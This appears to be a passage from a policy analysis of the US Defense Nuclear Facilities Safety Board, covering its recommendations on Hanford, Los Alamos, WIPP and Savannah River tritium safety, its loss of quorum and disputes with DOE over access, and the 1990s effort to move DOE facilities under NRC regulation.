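Hanford had 177 underground tanks holding more than 50 million gallons of radioactive waste, and nobody knew exactly what was in them. The 149 older tanks had only a single wall, and by the mid-1980s they had leaked about 500,000 gallons into the soil. Some people also feared an explosion, because certain tanks contained ferrocyanide, which can react violently with other waste if it gets hot and dry enough, and others produced hydrogen.

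The Board visited in December 1989. In March 1990, its consultants found no imminent risk of an explosion in the single-walled tanks. The Board still recommended closer monitoring. It judged the Department's plan inadequate and issued a second recommendation that October. Kouts told senators that the Board could move quickly because its members were free to meet informally. They had discussed the hydrogen problem on the day they heard of it and questioned the Department the next day.

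In July 1993 engineers installed a pump in tank 101-SY, where hydrogen had been building up under a crust and escaping in large bursts. The pump stirred the waste so that the gas came out steadily. The Board made another recommendation that year, to speed up sampling, and later samples showed that much of the ferrocyanide had broken down with age and was less dangerous than people had feared.

Congress also pressed for action, passing a law in November 1990 that required the Department to identify and monitor the most dangerous tanks, and Washington State was pressing for cleanup under its own agreement. The Board, Congress and the state probably all contributed to the installation of the pump.

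Monitoring and stirring made the waste safer to store but did not get rid of it. In 2012, the Board made another recommendation about flammable gas in the tanks. According to the Department of Energy, Washington's environmental regulator authorized the Department to begin feeding radioactive waste into the first part of a treatment plant in late fiscal year 2025, 35 years after the Board's first advice on the tanks.

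### A common safety system

By the mid-1990s the Board was looking beyond individual plants. After a reorganization in 1993, it was unclear which of the Department's offices were responsible for nuclear safety. In May 1994 the Board required the Department to describe its basic system for managing safety. The Board also reported that some managers were putting off compliance with existing safety orders while they waited for new regulations.

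Recommendation 95-2, issued in October 1995, asked the Department to build safety into the planning of all hazardous work. The method became known as Integrated Safety Management and has five steps:

1. Define the work.
2. Analyze its hazards.
3. Choose and put in place controls for those hazards.
4. Do the work within the controls.
5. Use what happened to improve the next job.

The Department accepted the recommendation, adopted the method as policy in 1996 and wrote it into its contracting rules the next year. This may be the Board's widest influence, because the method reached sites and jobs that its small staff would never have time to inspect.

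This recommendation is also the hardest to evaluate because it called for a process rather than a physical change, and a contractor can have all five steps on paper without following them. The system gave inspectors a standard to hold the contractor to, but it did not ensure that the contractor met it. The glovebox fires at Los Alamos since 2023 occurred in work whose hazards nobody had adequately evaluated, a failure at the second step.

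### Earthquake risk at Los Alamos

In October 2009 the Board warned that an earthquake could start a fire in the Plutonium Facility and spread plutonium beyond the site. The building's approved safety analysis put the possible dose to the public at more than 100 times the Department's guideline of 25 rem, even after allowing for safety controls. The Board asked for quick measures to reduce the danger and a longer-term plan to strengthen the building and its safety systems.

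The Department accepted the advice in February 2010 and sent a plan that July. Workers removed combustible material, put more of the plutonium in sturdy containers, and reinforced parts of the structure and some gloveboxes. DNFSB lists the recommendation as closed, and the last entry in its timeline is from January 2017.

These changes made the building safer, though it is hard to say by how much because the Department has since changed how it estimates doses. The Board was still waiting for some earthquake-related fire protection in October 2025. *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (Shetty, 2025) reports that the Board concluded in a review that month that the Department was putting new production capability ahead of safety infrastructure.

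The two agencies also still disagree about how to keep plutonium inside the building after an accident. The Board prefers active confinement, which uses fans to draw the air through filters. The Department favors a passive system, which relies on the building to hold most of the material in but may let some unfiltered air escape. The Board made a formal recommendation on active confinement in 2004, which the Secretary accepted and the Board later closed, but this evidently did not settle how the principle should apply to the country's main plutonium building.

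### The 2014 accidents at the New Mexico repository

On February 5, 2014, a truck hauling salt caught fire underground at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant. Everyone got out, though several workers needed treatment for smoke inhalation. Nine days later a drum of waste burst in another part of the mine. More than 20 workers took in small amounts of radioactive material, and a little escaped to the surface through dampers that did not seal properly. The repository stopped taking waste for nearly three years.

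The Department's investigators found that its own reviewers and the Board had reported many of the weaknesses before the fire, in areas such as fire protection, maintenance and emergency planning, and that managers had let them persist. The Department had the authority to insist on repairs but did not use it effectively. The Board could not order repairs, but it could have pressed harder. Its only recommendation devoted to the repository dated from 1991, eight years before the first waste arrived.

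The drum burst because workers at Los Alamos had packed nitrate salts in it with a wheat-based cat litter, and the mixture heated up. Better fire protection at the repository would not have prevented that. The missing check was at Los Alamos, where the Department oversaw the work and the Board had inspectors. An outside regulator might have missed the mixture too, unless it reviewed changes in how workers packed the waste.

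In September 2014 the Board recommended better emergency preparation across the weapons complex, and it has since closed that recommendation. Physical repairs took much longer. The repository's new ventilation system entered service on July 12, 2025, more than 11 years after the release. In May 2024 the Board had questioned whether the system's air monitors would work reliably underground. The Department answered that it would at first filter all the air while it tested the monitors. This is sensible because constant filtering works without a monitor first having to detect a leak.

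The Department of Energy reports that some of the nitrate waste from Los Alamos was still at a commercial site in Texas in fiscal year 2025, while officials worked out how to prepare it for shipment. At the repository, the Board complained in June 2025 about worn hoists that workers may need for escape. The Department agreed that the hoists were unreliable but denied that this was a safety problem. It completed repairs to one shaft that September and planned work on another.

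### The recommendation the Department rejected

Recommendation 2019-2 concerned the Savannah River buildings where workers process and store tritium. Tritium gas is not especially dangerous to breathe, because the body does not retain it. But if the gas burns, it forms radioactive water vapor, which people absorb through their lungs and skin. The same amount of tritium then gives a dose 15,000 to 20,000 times higher, according to DNFSB's *Recommendation 2019-02* (2019).

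The Board was worried about a large fire, an explosion or a crane dropping its load. Calculations from 2008 put the dose to workers in nearby buildings at up to 6,300 rem. The contractor's later analysis put it above 18,000 rem in some cases. The Board's staff estimated that someone who took in enough tritium for a total dose of 18,000 rem would reach the threshold for radiation sickness within two hours. Within about six hours, the dose would reach a level that kills half of people without treatment, and keep rising. Hundreds of people worked in the surrounding area, and a training building with a cafeteria stood about 300 meters away.

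These are worst-case estimates, and such an accident is unlikely in any one year. The safety analysis put several of the accidents in a category with a yearly chance between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100. Over 50 years, the chance of at least one such accident would be about 0.5% at the low end of that range and about 40% at the high end. The Board acknowledged that it did not have enough data to be more precise.

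The history troubled the Board as much as the doses did. In the early 1990s the Department and its contractor limited the amount of tritium in the main building and built more than a dozen heavy safes to protect containers from a collapsing stack. By 1999 managers had downgraded these improvements or inspectors had found them ineffective. After the Board complained, the Department made new improvements, but managers had downgraded those too by 2011. NNSA then promised a new safety analysis, but the contractor did not submit it until 2017, and two years later NNSA had not approved a revised version.

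Emergency drills did not prepare people for an accident on this scale. The most demanding drills assumed doses below 5 rem, and the site had never practiced evacuating many workers after a tritium release. The Board recommended immediate steps, such as keeping less tritium or fewer people in the area, followed by permanent controls and a review of emergency and medical services.

On September 10, 2019, NNSA's head, Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, rejected the entire recommendation on the Secretary's behalf. The Department of Energy's *DOE Response to Recommendation 2019-2 of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2019) gives her reasons. NNSA had already reduced the amount of tritium, expected to approve the new safety analysis that year, and planned a new building to replace an old one. It also ran about 50 emergency drills a year. She argued that a formal plan for the Board would duplicate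 this work and slow it down. The Department also called the dose estimates extremely conservative, because they assumed that several buildings would release all their tritium within 20 minutes and that nobody would act to reduce their exposure.

Gordon-Hagerty also emphasized in the response that the dose to the public would stay below the Department's guideline of 25 rem. That may be true, but perhaps not by much. The highest public dose in the 2008 calculations was 13 rem, and the contractor later found that newer methods could multiply the public dose by up to 3.45, to about 45 rem. NNSA had roughly halved the tritium limit in 2011, which would reduce that to about 22 rem. The true figure could be lower, since the multiplier is an upper bound. But the Board was mainly concerned about workers, whose estimated doses were hundreds of times higher.

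The Board repeated its advice in December. It accepted that the Department was working on the problem but doubted that the work would "fully address the high consequences to workers". According to Leone's *DOE Report to Congress Steers Clear of DNFSB Battle* (2020), the Board also feared that the Department had rejected its advice because most of the people at risk were the Department's own employees and contractors. If workers did not count as part of the public, much of the Board's advice would have no legal basis. In its *Notice of Availability of the Report on the Secretary of Energy's Final Decision* (2020), the National Nuclear Security Administration denied this, saying that it disagreed with the Board's analysis, not its authority, and that the Board had offered nothing new.

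The Secretary's refusal became final in January 2020. The Board's staff reviewed NNSA's own improvements that June and questioned whether they were enough (Savannah River Site Watch, 2020). The new safety analysis took effect in October 2024, about five years after NNSA had expected to approve it and 13 years after it had promised one. It added formal controls against fires, dropped loads and vehicle crashes. The Board now requires an annual report and briefing on the remaining work and still lists the recommendation as open.

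NNSA was therefore right that improvements were under way, but badly wrong about how long they would take. Accepting a recommendation might not have sped up the work, given how long other plans have taken, but it would at least have given the Department a one-year deadline and required it to explain any delay to Congress.

### Cost and the value of early advice

The Senate Armed Services Committee worried in 1987 that a safety board would demand expensive protection against remote dangers, and critics have repeated that complaint since. In 2017 the Board's chairman, Sean Sullivan, proposed abolishing it as a redundant relic of the Cold War. Critics can cite the K-reactor, which ran only briefly after the Department spent years preparing its crews and equipment. But the effort was wasted because demand for tritium fell, and Watkins had wanted the restart.

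The law requires the Board to weigh feasibility, and to assess risk when it has enough data. But it is hard to put a value on preventing an accident. The Alliance for Nuclear Accountability, a coalition of nonprofit groups, argues that the Board's recommendations have saved millions of dollars by preventing accidents and giving the Department reasons to change or cancel projects. Shetty quotes this claim, but the coalition advocates for the Board, and supporting the claim would require a project-by-project comparison.

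Advice is probably easiest to follow before construction, when engineers only have to change drawings. In fiscal year 2024 the Board questioned the design of the new pit plant at Savannah River, which relied on workers to see or smell a spill or fire and leave before they received any dose. NNSA upgraded the gloveboxes, added local alarms and improved the fire suppression system. The Board commended the changes in May 2025. NNSA may have already planned some of them, but the Board got a substantial result without issuing a formal recommendation.

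Cases like this make the tally a poor measure of the Board's recent influence. According to GAO, in fiscal year 2024 the Board sent the Department 20 letters with technical reports on safety problems, and 10 of the letters required a response. In one letter, the Board questioned the safety of lithium-ion batteries at a Nevada weapons building. The contractor's staff later declared a possible gap in the safety analysis, and a temporary safeguard was still in place at the end of fiscal year 2025.

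### The two most recent recommendations

In Recommendation 2020-1, the Board asked the Department of Energy to strengthen its nuclear safety rules, including those for aging buildings. The Department drew up a plan with 17 milestones and completed 11 of them before fiscal year 2025, including all the work on aging buildings. Three others then fell behind schedule. The Department told Congress that it had paused work on directives and standards in order to address the President's executive orders.

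The Board made its latest recommendation in January 2024, after finding that Los Alamos had not analyzed some accidents that could happen while moving radioactive material around the site, such as a truck going off a steep cliff. That October, the Department produced a plan with six deliverables. It sent the Board one of them, a survey of the problem at other sites, in August 2025, but the same pause delayed another. By April 2026 the Board was sending the Department a list of overdue safety information, according to Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*.

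## Whether advice survives when the Department withholds cooperation

The Board can advise only on what it knows, and most of its information comes from the Department. The Department cut back the Board's access in 2018 and again in 2026. In 2018 the Board had enough members to hold hearings and publicize the dispute, and Congress changed the law in the Board's favor. In 2026 the Board had one member, and it still did not have full access in late November.

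### Order 140.1

In 2017 the Board's chairman, Sean Sullivan, proposed to the White House budget office that the government abolish the Board, but Congress kept it. That October the head of NNSA, Frank Klotz, urged the Board to stop publishing inspection reports, according to Scientific American. Local groups relied on those reports. Ralph Hutchison, who monitored the Oak Ridge site for one such group, said the reports gave citizens "a window into the operations" of the plants.

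The larger dispute began in May 2018, when the Department issued Order 140.1, which it had written without the Board's collaboration. The order replaced the Department's manual on dealing with the Board, which the two agencies had first developed together in 1996. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2020) reports that Deputy Secretary Dan Brouillette called the manual outdated and said it had blurred the line between the Department, which owned and regulated the plants, and its outside advisers. Officials had used some of the Board's comments, but they considered the order an internal document.

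At the Board's hearing that August, its staff testified that they had struggled to get information since May, including documents about a worker's complaint at Los Alamos and safety problems at the Plutonium Facility, Insurance Journal (2018) reported. Department officials denied that their approach to safety had changed and refused to suspend the order. In September the chairman complained to the Secretary that the order treated workers and other people on site as exempt from the Board's oversight. Such an exemption would have removed most of the basis for the tritium recommendation that the Department rejected a year later, since that recommendation mainly concerned workers. The Secretary replied in December that the order did not hinder the Board's work.

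In December 2019, Congress wrote the safety of employees and contractors into the Board's mission, clarified when the Secretary could refuse access, and directed the Department to work with the Board on its objections to the order. In October 2020, GAO reported that the order had been inconsistent with the law even before the amendments. The order had restricted information in ways the law did not, and it had conflicted with a long-standing practice of letting Board staff attend certain safety meetings at Pantex.

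By then the Department had issued a revised order, 140.1A, but the Board's officials still worried that a Secretary could interpret the power to deny access too broadly. GAO recommended a written agreement, and the Department and the Board signed a memorandum of understanding in February 2022. The Department did not refuse any of the Board's requests in 2021 or the first half of 2022, according to ExchangeMonitor (2022). The Department rejected GAO's advice to train its staff more thoroughly on the revised order.

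This episode is good evidence for the advisory model, because publicity led Congress to correct the Department. But the new law took 19 months and the written agreement almost four years. The correction also depended on the Board's power to hold hearings and Congress's willingness to act.

### The empty seats

The Board last had all five members in 2017, and Presidents of both parties have left seats empty since. In December 2022 it had three members and President Biden had nominated nobody else, according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB quorum could become issue in 2023* (2022). It lost its quorum in October 2023 and did not regain it until July 2024. Biden nominated William White, a former acting head of the Department's cleanup office. A Senate committee endorsed White unanimously in September 2024, but the full Senate had not voted by mid-December (Barber, *Clock ticking on Ike White nomination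 to DNFSB*, 2024), and he never joined the Board.

The Board lost its quorum for the second time in January 2025, when its chair, Joyce Connery, retired. That left Thomas Summers and Patricia Lee, and Lee became the only member when Summers's term ended on October 18. Summers understood that the administration was vetting two candidates, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Departing DNFSB acting head cautiously optimistic on watchdog's future*. A month later no nomination had reached the Senate, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *The Inspector General's Assessment of the Most Serious Management and Performance Challenges* (2025). Lee was still signing the Board's letters alone in July 2026.

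One of the 2019 amendments made the shortage worse. Members could previously stay after their terms ended until a successor arrived. The Board's members had been divided, and Congress wanted more turnover, so it let members stay only if their departure would leave the Board without a quorum. By October 2025 the Board had already lost its quorum, so Summers had to leave. Lee will have to leave for the same reason when her term ends in October 2027, unless enough new members join before then.

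Congress also required the President, within 180 days of the end of a member's term, to nominate a replacement or explain the delay to the Senate Armed Services Committee, with further reports every 90 days. For Summers's seat, the 180 days ended in mid-April 2026. The law sets no penalty for leaving a seat empty.

Even a President willing to fill vacant seats would need time. Summers and Lee told GAO (2025) that their nominations and confirmations had each taken more than a year. A new member's five-year term starts when the previous term for that seat expires, so Lee had already lost nearly two years of hers when she was sworn in.

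### What one member can do

In December 2022 Congress allowed the chair to use most of the Board's powers for up to a year when the Board has no quorum, in consultation with another member. To make a formal recommendation or start an investigation, the chair must also notify Congress that there is no quorum, wait 30 days and get another member's agreement. Summers and Lee could therefore have made a recommendation during most of 2025, but they did not. After Summers left, Lee had nobody to consult, and the one-year period ended in January 2026.

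| Power | Two members, most of 2025 | One member, after January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal recommendations | Available if both agreed | Lapsed |
| New formal investigations | Available if both agreed | Lapsed |
| Hearings | Available | Unclear |
| Demands for reports from the Secretary | Available | The Board still makes them, but some Department officials cite the lack of a quorum for not answering |
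| Inspections and informal advice by staff | Available | Available |

It is unclear whether the Board could hold hearings with fewer than three members. The law allows it, but Board officials told GAO that the Board would be unable to.

The loss of formal recommendations matters most, because the Secretary has to answer them publicly. Without them, the Board also loses its emergency route to the President. Lee and the Board's roughly 110 staff can still write to the Secretary about a danger, but the Secretary can leave the letter unanswered with few consequences.

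The Department must give the Board access whether or not the Board has a quorum. In 2025 Department officials told GAO that the Board's status did not affect their day-to-day dealings with it. By April 2026, according to DNFSB (2026), some career officials were citing the lack of a quorum as their reason for not responding to some requests. Lee replied that the law made no such exception and that the Board had delegated some functions to her and the staff.

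### The March 2026 memorandum

Lee (2026) told Congress in January that the Department had not formally denied the Board any information in the second half of 2025, although it had delayed some responses. NNSA began withdrawing access later that month. On March 10, senior officials James McConnell of NNSA and Greg Sosson of the cleanup office sent the Department's site managers a memorandum on how to deal with the Board.

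McConnell and Sosson wrote that the Department must cooperate fully with the Board's lawful work. But they said that field offices had complained of requests that went beyond the Board's authority, and they described several limits:

- **Drafts.** Staff were not to give the Board draft rules or records of internal deliberations. The Board could review only standards already in force.
- **Other buildings.** The Board had no authority over non-nuclear buildings or those that did no defense work, even on a site it oversaw.
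- **Weapons.** The safety of the weapons themselves was outside its remit.

Anyone who thought a request might exceed the Board's authority was to withhold the information and refer the matter to headquarters and its lawyers.

There are reasonable arguments for these limits. Officials may be less frank in a draft if they expect outsiders to read it, and the President and the Secretary have a legitimate interest in confidential advice. Congress excluded weapon safety and non-defense buildings from the Board's functions. The Board also only advises, so its inspectors have no right to direct work at a plant, as the two officials pointed out.

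The Board's lawyers raised objections on March 18 and had received no answer by late April, when Lee set out the objections in a letter to the Secretary. The law requires access to whatever "the Board considers necessary", so the Department cannot decide what is necessary. Under a narrow exception, the Secretary can deny access to a person who lacks a security clearance or does not need the information for their duties. The Board's right of access also covers drafts. The 2019 ban on publishing "deliberative process information" would make little sense if the Board had no right to see it, and the Department had accepted that right in Order 140.1A, which was still in effect.

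Lee also pointed out that the memorandum cited the law's exclusion of weapon safety but left out the next sentence, which gives the Board access to any information on weapons that it needs for its work.

The Board has the better legal argument on drafts and on who decides what it needs. GAO had rejected similar restrictions in the 2018 order. The Department's claim that the Board may review only current standards is also hard to reconcile with the Board's legal duty to recommend changes to them. The Department has a stronger case on non-nuclear buildings, which the Board does not oversee. But the Board may still need information about such a building if, for instance, it competes with a nuclear one for repair money.

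### Eight refusals

In a letter to Congress on July 10, DNFSB (2026) called its problems with access the most significant in its history. It listed eight requests that the Department had explicitly denied in the first half of the year:

| What the Board wanted | What NNSA did or said |
|---|---|
| To join a regular safety call between NNSA and its sites | Said the call was only for NNSA and its contractors, but shared the slides |
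| Reports by senior managers in Nevada, and notices of startups | Stopped sending them, then removed material on other facilities |
| The Nevada site's schedule of safety-basis work | Removed material on other facilities |
| Weekly highlights from the Y-12 field office | Said they contained deliberative or "pre-decisional" information |
| To observe meetings on which buildings and equipment to upgrade | Said the talks were pre-decisional and largely about facilities outside the Board's remit |
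| Expert reviews behind the two Pantex exemptions | Said they were strictly for internal use |
| To observe meetings that plan nuclear experiments in Nevada | Declined after an "internal review" |
| The schedule of those experiments | Said it went beyond the Board's mission |

Some of these losses are minor. An inspector stationed at Y-12 can ask managers about much of what the weekly highlights would have contained. The Pantex reviews are more important because they contain the technical case for exempting buildings from the safety-basis rules, and without them the Board cannot properly judge whether NNSA had good reasons. NNSA had already granted both exemptions when it refused to release the reviews in June, so it could hardly claim that the matter was undecided.

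Half of the refusals concerned Nevada, where the Board has no resident inspector and depends more on documents. In April, its staff met the field office's lawyer to discuss a "recent trend" of denials, according to DNFSB's *Nevada National Security Site (NNSS) Cognizant Engineer Report for April 2026* (2026). Neugeboren reported on November 23 that the problem continued (*Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access to Nevada's nuclear site*, 2026).

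The Board also counted long delays as denials in practice. The Department had not handed over its draft changes to the radiation protection rule, which the Board had wanted by December 2025, or a finished internal study of pit production. It had missed the deadline for the annual report on tritium safety at Savannah River, which the Board had demanded after the Department rejected Recommendation 2019-2. In six months it had answered three of the Board's demands for reports and delivered none of the outstanding work it had promised in response to formal recommendations. When a reporter asked about the July letter, the Department did not immediately respond, according to an article reposted by the Los Alamos Study Group (2026), a watchdog group.

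Congress could step in again, as it did in 2019. But it had not amended the law on the Board's membership and quorum since December 2022, according to *42 U.S.C. § 2286* in the legal database Counsel Stack, which is current through Public Law 119-99.

### Reviews the Board could not finish

The most serious consequence so far involves an underground laboratory for nuclear experiments in Nevada. NNSA's leaders were considering exempting it from rules on automatic fire suppression, on protecting people's lives in a fire, and on underground facilities, although NNSA's own expert-led analysis had concluded that an exemption was not technically justifiable. The Board's staff tried for five months in 2025 to discuss the fire plans with NNSA. According to Lee, NNSA's leaders conditionally approved the exemption before that discussion took place.

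The conditions may provide enough protection, and NNSA might have made the same decision after hearing from the Board. But the Board lost its chance to advise beforehand because the Department, though it never formally refused a request, delayed its response until the decision was made.

The other review concerned the electrical testers that Pantex workers use while assembling and taking apart nuclear explosives. A faulty tester could send stray electricity into the device. The Board's staff asked for 33 documents from NNSA headquarters, Pantex and Sandia National Laboratories. NNSA took part in two sets of meetings in January and February 2026. On March 11, a day after the date on the memorandum, it paused cooperation to consider whether the subject was within the Board's jurisdiction. It had not announced an answer by July.

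The testers are well within the Board's jurisdiction because Pantex's own safety basis relies on them to protect the plant and its workers. NNSA could argue that they concern the safety of the weapon, which Congress excluded from that jurisdiction.

The public also began to see less of the Board's work. By July 23 the Board had suspended publication of many of its routine reports on the sites, according to Exchange Monitor. The Board took this step itself, so it is not another refusal by the Department. Publicity was supposed to make up for the Board's lack of power, and without the reports, neighbors and journalists have less information. Some findings still became public, such as a September staff report on the waste repository in New Mexico, which the trade press described in October.

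### Fires and near misses

That report covered two accidents that the repository narrowly avoided in August 2026, according to ExchangeMonitor's *WIPP experienced two 'near misses' in August, DNFSB says* (2026). Two months earlier, Los Alamos had a glovebox fire, which Horwath's *Federal safety board raises concerns about glove box fire at Los Alamos* (2026) reported as the fourth preventable one since 2023. These events alone do not show that weaker oversight caused them.

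One problem is that the count of fires begins in 2023, two years before the Board lost its quorum for the second time and three years before the March memorandum. The decision to rely on substitutes for automatic fire suppression in the gloveboxes came even earlier.

The restrictions also fell mostly outside Los Alamos. None of the eight explicit refusals was specific to that site, where the Board still had resident inspectors who could investigate the June fire. The plants are busier too, so the number of accidents could rise even if each job were as safe as before. And four fires and two near misses are too few to establish a trend.

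A fairer test would compare accidents per hour of hazardous work before and after 2025, at sites where the Board lost access and sites where it did not. Even that would miss much of the possible damage, because if the Nevada laboratory has inadequate fire protection, people may not find out until there is a fire, which could be decades away or never happen. Fewer reported near misses would not prove that the plants had become safer, because inspectors with less access would probably find fewer problems.

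### Which problems a regulator would share

A President can leave seats empty at a regulator as easily as at the Board, and may also be able to dismiss the regulator's members. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (June 29, 2026), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Congress could not limit the President's power to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission, and overruled a 1935 precedent that had protected them. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the President can now probably remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will.

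The ruling probably changes little for the Board. Its members have five-year terms, but the section of the law that creates their posts does not limit the President's power to remove them, so a President could probably have dismissed them before the ruling. The Court was also concerned with agencies that exercise executive power, for example by issuing binding rules to private parties or suing them, and the Board does neither.

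The ruling matters more for proposals to replace the Board with a regulator. A body that could write binding rules for the weapons plants and punish contractors for breaking them would have the kind of power the Court says a President must control. Its members could refuse to approve an unsafe plant, but the President could probably replace them if they did. The regulator would still be separate from the Department, but Congress could no longer count on protecting it from a President who put production first.

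The quorum rule has increased the President's control over the Board. A President who wants less oversight of the weapons plants can leave seats empty until the Board lacks a quorum and loses its strongest tool, while the plants keep running. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could use quorum requirements to limit a President's control over a commission, because a commission with too few members cannot act. That may work when a President wants the commission to do something.

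A regulator's seats might be less likely than the Board's to stay vacant for long. The NRC returned to five members in December 2025, when the Board had one, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nuclear Commission Gains Fifth Member With Weaver Confirmation* (2025). The administration wanted more reactors, and companies generally need the NRC's approval to build commercial ones, so both had a reason to want a working commission. By contrast, the Department can open a weapons plant without waiting for the Board. A full commission can still come under pressure from the administration. Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, who supported the new commissioner, warned that the NRC's members had to resist that pressure and put safety first.

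Withheld information is more of a problem for advisers than for regulators. An operator can also hide things from a regulator, but doing so is risky when it needs the regulator's permission. The Board's questions did not delay the decision on the fire exemption at the Nevada laboratory. An outside regulator would have required NNSA to apply for the exemption and defend its reasons. If NNSA had ignored the regulator's questions for five months, it would have gone without the exemption for those five months.

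New Mexico can put more pressure on the Department because it regulates hazardous waste at the Department's repository in the state. Bryan's *New Mexico says 2,600 drums of radioactive waste at US lab ...* reports that the state's environment department moved on December 4, 2026, to revoke the repository's permit to store such waste, which the Department could not ignore as it could a letter.

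## The attempt to bring in outside regulators, 1995 to 1999

In December 1996 the Department announced that it would ask Congress to put its nuclear facilities under NRC regulation, leaving the weapons plants until last. The NRC then tried out its methods at three of the Department's facilities, none of which did weapons work, and the two agencies drew opposite conclusions from the results. The Department dropped the plan in February 1999.

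### The 1995 advisory committee

Secretary Hazel O'Leary said in 1993 that the Department would seek outside regulation of worker safety. In February 1994 four members of the House introduced a bill that went further, requiring an NRC license for every new weapons or research facility and creating a presidential commission to review the existing ones. John Ahearne, a former chairman of the NRC, testified that the NRC should regulate the weapons plants. The Board's chairman, John Conway, opposed this, and the Department asked for time to study the idea. The bill never came to a vote.

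The Department's study began in January 1995, when O'Leary announced a 25-member Advisory Committee on External Regulation. Its co-chairs were Ahearne and Gerard Scannell, a former director of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates safety in most American workplaces. The other members came from federal, state and tribal governments, industry, universities and the public. The committee held eight two-day public meetings, according to *Toward External Regulation of the Department of Energy Nuclear Facilities*, by Department officials Stephens and Coleman.

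The committee argued mainly from history. The General Accounting Office's *Clear Strategy on External Regulation Needed for Worker and Nuclear Facility Safety* (1998) quotes the committee's conclusion that widespread contamination, and the immense cost of cleaning it up, were "clear evidence that self-regulation has failed". The committee also found that the Department had used secrecy to deflect public scrutiny. It thought the Department should have outside regulators for the same reasons that industry and other federal agencies have them.

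In December 1995 the committee recommended outside regulation of nearly all aspects of safety, divided among several agencies:

- Either the NRC or a restructured Board would regulate the safety of nuclear facilities.
- OSHA would protect workers, except where this could interfere with nuclear safety, for example where a mistake might start a chain reaction.
- The Environmental Protection Agency would continue to regulate environmental protection.
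- States would have roles similar to those they have in the private sector.

The Department would still regulate the safety of nuclear explosives and, at least at first, the protection of nuclear material against theft.

The committee could not agree on whether the NRC or the Board should be the nuclear regulator. Joseph DiNunno, who sat on both the committee and the Board, thought the report's drafters had a strong bias toward the NRC. In *Statement by Joseph J. DiNunno* (1995), he preferred to expand the Board because it was small, adaptable and already oversaw the Department's most hazardous work. He did not want to distract the NRC from commercial reactors.

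DiNunno agreed that in principle the Department no longer had a reason to regulate its own nuclear work, apart from some weapons activities, but he refused to endorse the report as a whole. He argued that most of the contamination dated from before 1980 and that environmental regulators had since gained authority over much of the Department's work. In his view, the committee was therefore proposing more outside regulation without having compared its costs and benefits. He also saw no support for the claim that a regulator would make the plants much safer than a well-run internal program overseen by the Board.

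DiNunno's argument about the contamination had merit. The reactor problems of the 1980s were stronger evidence against self-regulation, but like the contamination, they predated the Board. The committee could therefore show that self-regulation had failed without the Board's advice, but not that it would fail with it.

### O'Leary's plan

O'Leary accepted the committee's main conclusion. In January 1996, Grumbly, the acting Under Secretary, told the Board that he would lead a task force to plan the move to outside regulation (Grumbly 1996). The task force, made up of 22 federal employees, mostly from the Department, narrowed the choices to two. Under the first, the NRC and the Board would share the work permanently, for a combined $50 million to $60 million a year. Under the second, the NRC would take over every facility within about ten years and absorb the Board's staff, for $150 million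 to $200 million a year.

Those figures covered only the overseers' costs. Department staff estimated that the all-NRC option would cost the Department itself another $3.9 billion to $7.4 billion over more than ten years. The lower figure assumed that one license could cover many facilities at a site, and that productivity would rise by 40% in ten years, as it had at commercial nuclear plants.

O'Leary chose the all-NRC option. The NRC would start regulating research facilities in the first five years and cleanup sites in the next five. Stephens and Coleman wrote that it would begin regulating the weapons plants at the end of the ten years, but the NRC's chairman, Shirley Jackson, later said that there would be a separate decision at that point, based on a recommendation to the President.

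The NRC, which had declined to regulate the weapons plants in 1987, endorsed the plan in March 1997 on condition that it received enough money, staff and legal authority. By then O'Leary had left office, and the Department had not sent Congress a bill. That June her successor, Federico Peña, agreed with Jackson to try simulated regulation first. They planned six to ten trials over two years, after which the agencies would decide together whether to ask for legislation. Department officials told GAO that this was a "more business-like" approach and not a change of position. GAO disagreed, because the Department had gone from planning how to bring in a regulator to asking whether it wanted one.

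### The three trials

The NRC had no legal authority over the facilities in the trials. Its staff inspected each one and compared it with the safety standards they thought appropriate. At Berkeley and Oak Ridge they also worked through a mock licensing process. The agencies wanted to know what the NRC's oversight would add, what the facilities would have to change, how much it would cost and who should hold the license.

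| Facility | Its work | Main regulatory problem | Site work finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, California | Research using particle accelerators and radioactive material | The NRC had no authority over accelerators | End of 1997 |
| Radiochemical Engineering Development Center, Oak Ridge | Processing heavy radioactive elements by remote control behind shielding | NRC rules did not treat some of these elements as able to sustain a chain reaction | June 1998 |
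| Receiving Basin for Offsite Fuel, Savannah River | Storing used fuel, mostly from research reactors | The basin did not meet NRC rules for keeping track of nuclear material | September 1998 |

The NRC judged all three facilities safe. Two of the three main problems were gaps in the law or the NRC's own rules, not dangers at the sites. At Oak Ridge, the rules, read strictly, would have required an expensive alarm system for accidental chain reactions. The staff thought the shielding and the limits on material made the risk low enough to justify an exemption.

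The Savannah River basin was the facility in the trials closest to the weapons program. It shared security arrangements with the defense facilities around it, and the Board listed it among the defense nuclear facilities whose safety agreements it was tracking. But the basin was used to store fuel, and the Department planned to empty it around 2006, so the NRC would probably never have regulated it under O'Leary's plan. Jackson asked why it was in the trials at all. Patricia Rathbun of the NRC's task force replied that the Department had proposed it and there had been no other options, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Briefing on Status of External Regulation of DOE Facilities* (1999).

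All three facilities had volunteered, and managers at Berkeley told GAO they were very confident of a good result. The Oak Ridge and Savannah River facilities had recently updated their safety analyses. Carl Paperiello, who presented the findings to the NRC's commissioners in March 1999, said he could not rule out that the facilities looked safe partly because of how they had been selected.

GAO had warned about this ten months earlier. The Department's weapons and cleanup programs funded 80% of its roughly 3,500 nuclear facilities, but the trials included no reactors, weapons plants or heavily contaminated sites, the kinds of facility that had prompted the call for a regulator. GAO recommended that the Department state its position clearly and adopt a strategy with goals and deadlines that showed how the trials would contribute. It also told Congress in *Department of Energy* (1998), testimony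 from the same day, that the Department's position was unclear.

The Department disagreed and said later trials would explore all the important issues. The agencies had scheduled a fourth trial at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, but it never took place. Jackson said the agencies had left out defense facilities because they expected to learn from regulating simpler ones first. That was a reasonable order for a ten-year plan, but stopping early would leave outside regulation untested at the weapons plants.

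### Why the cost estimates differed

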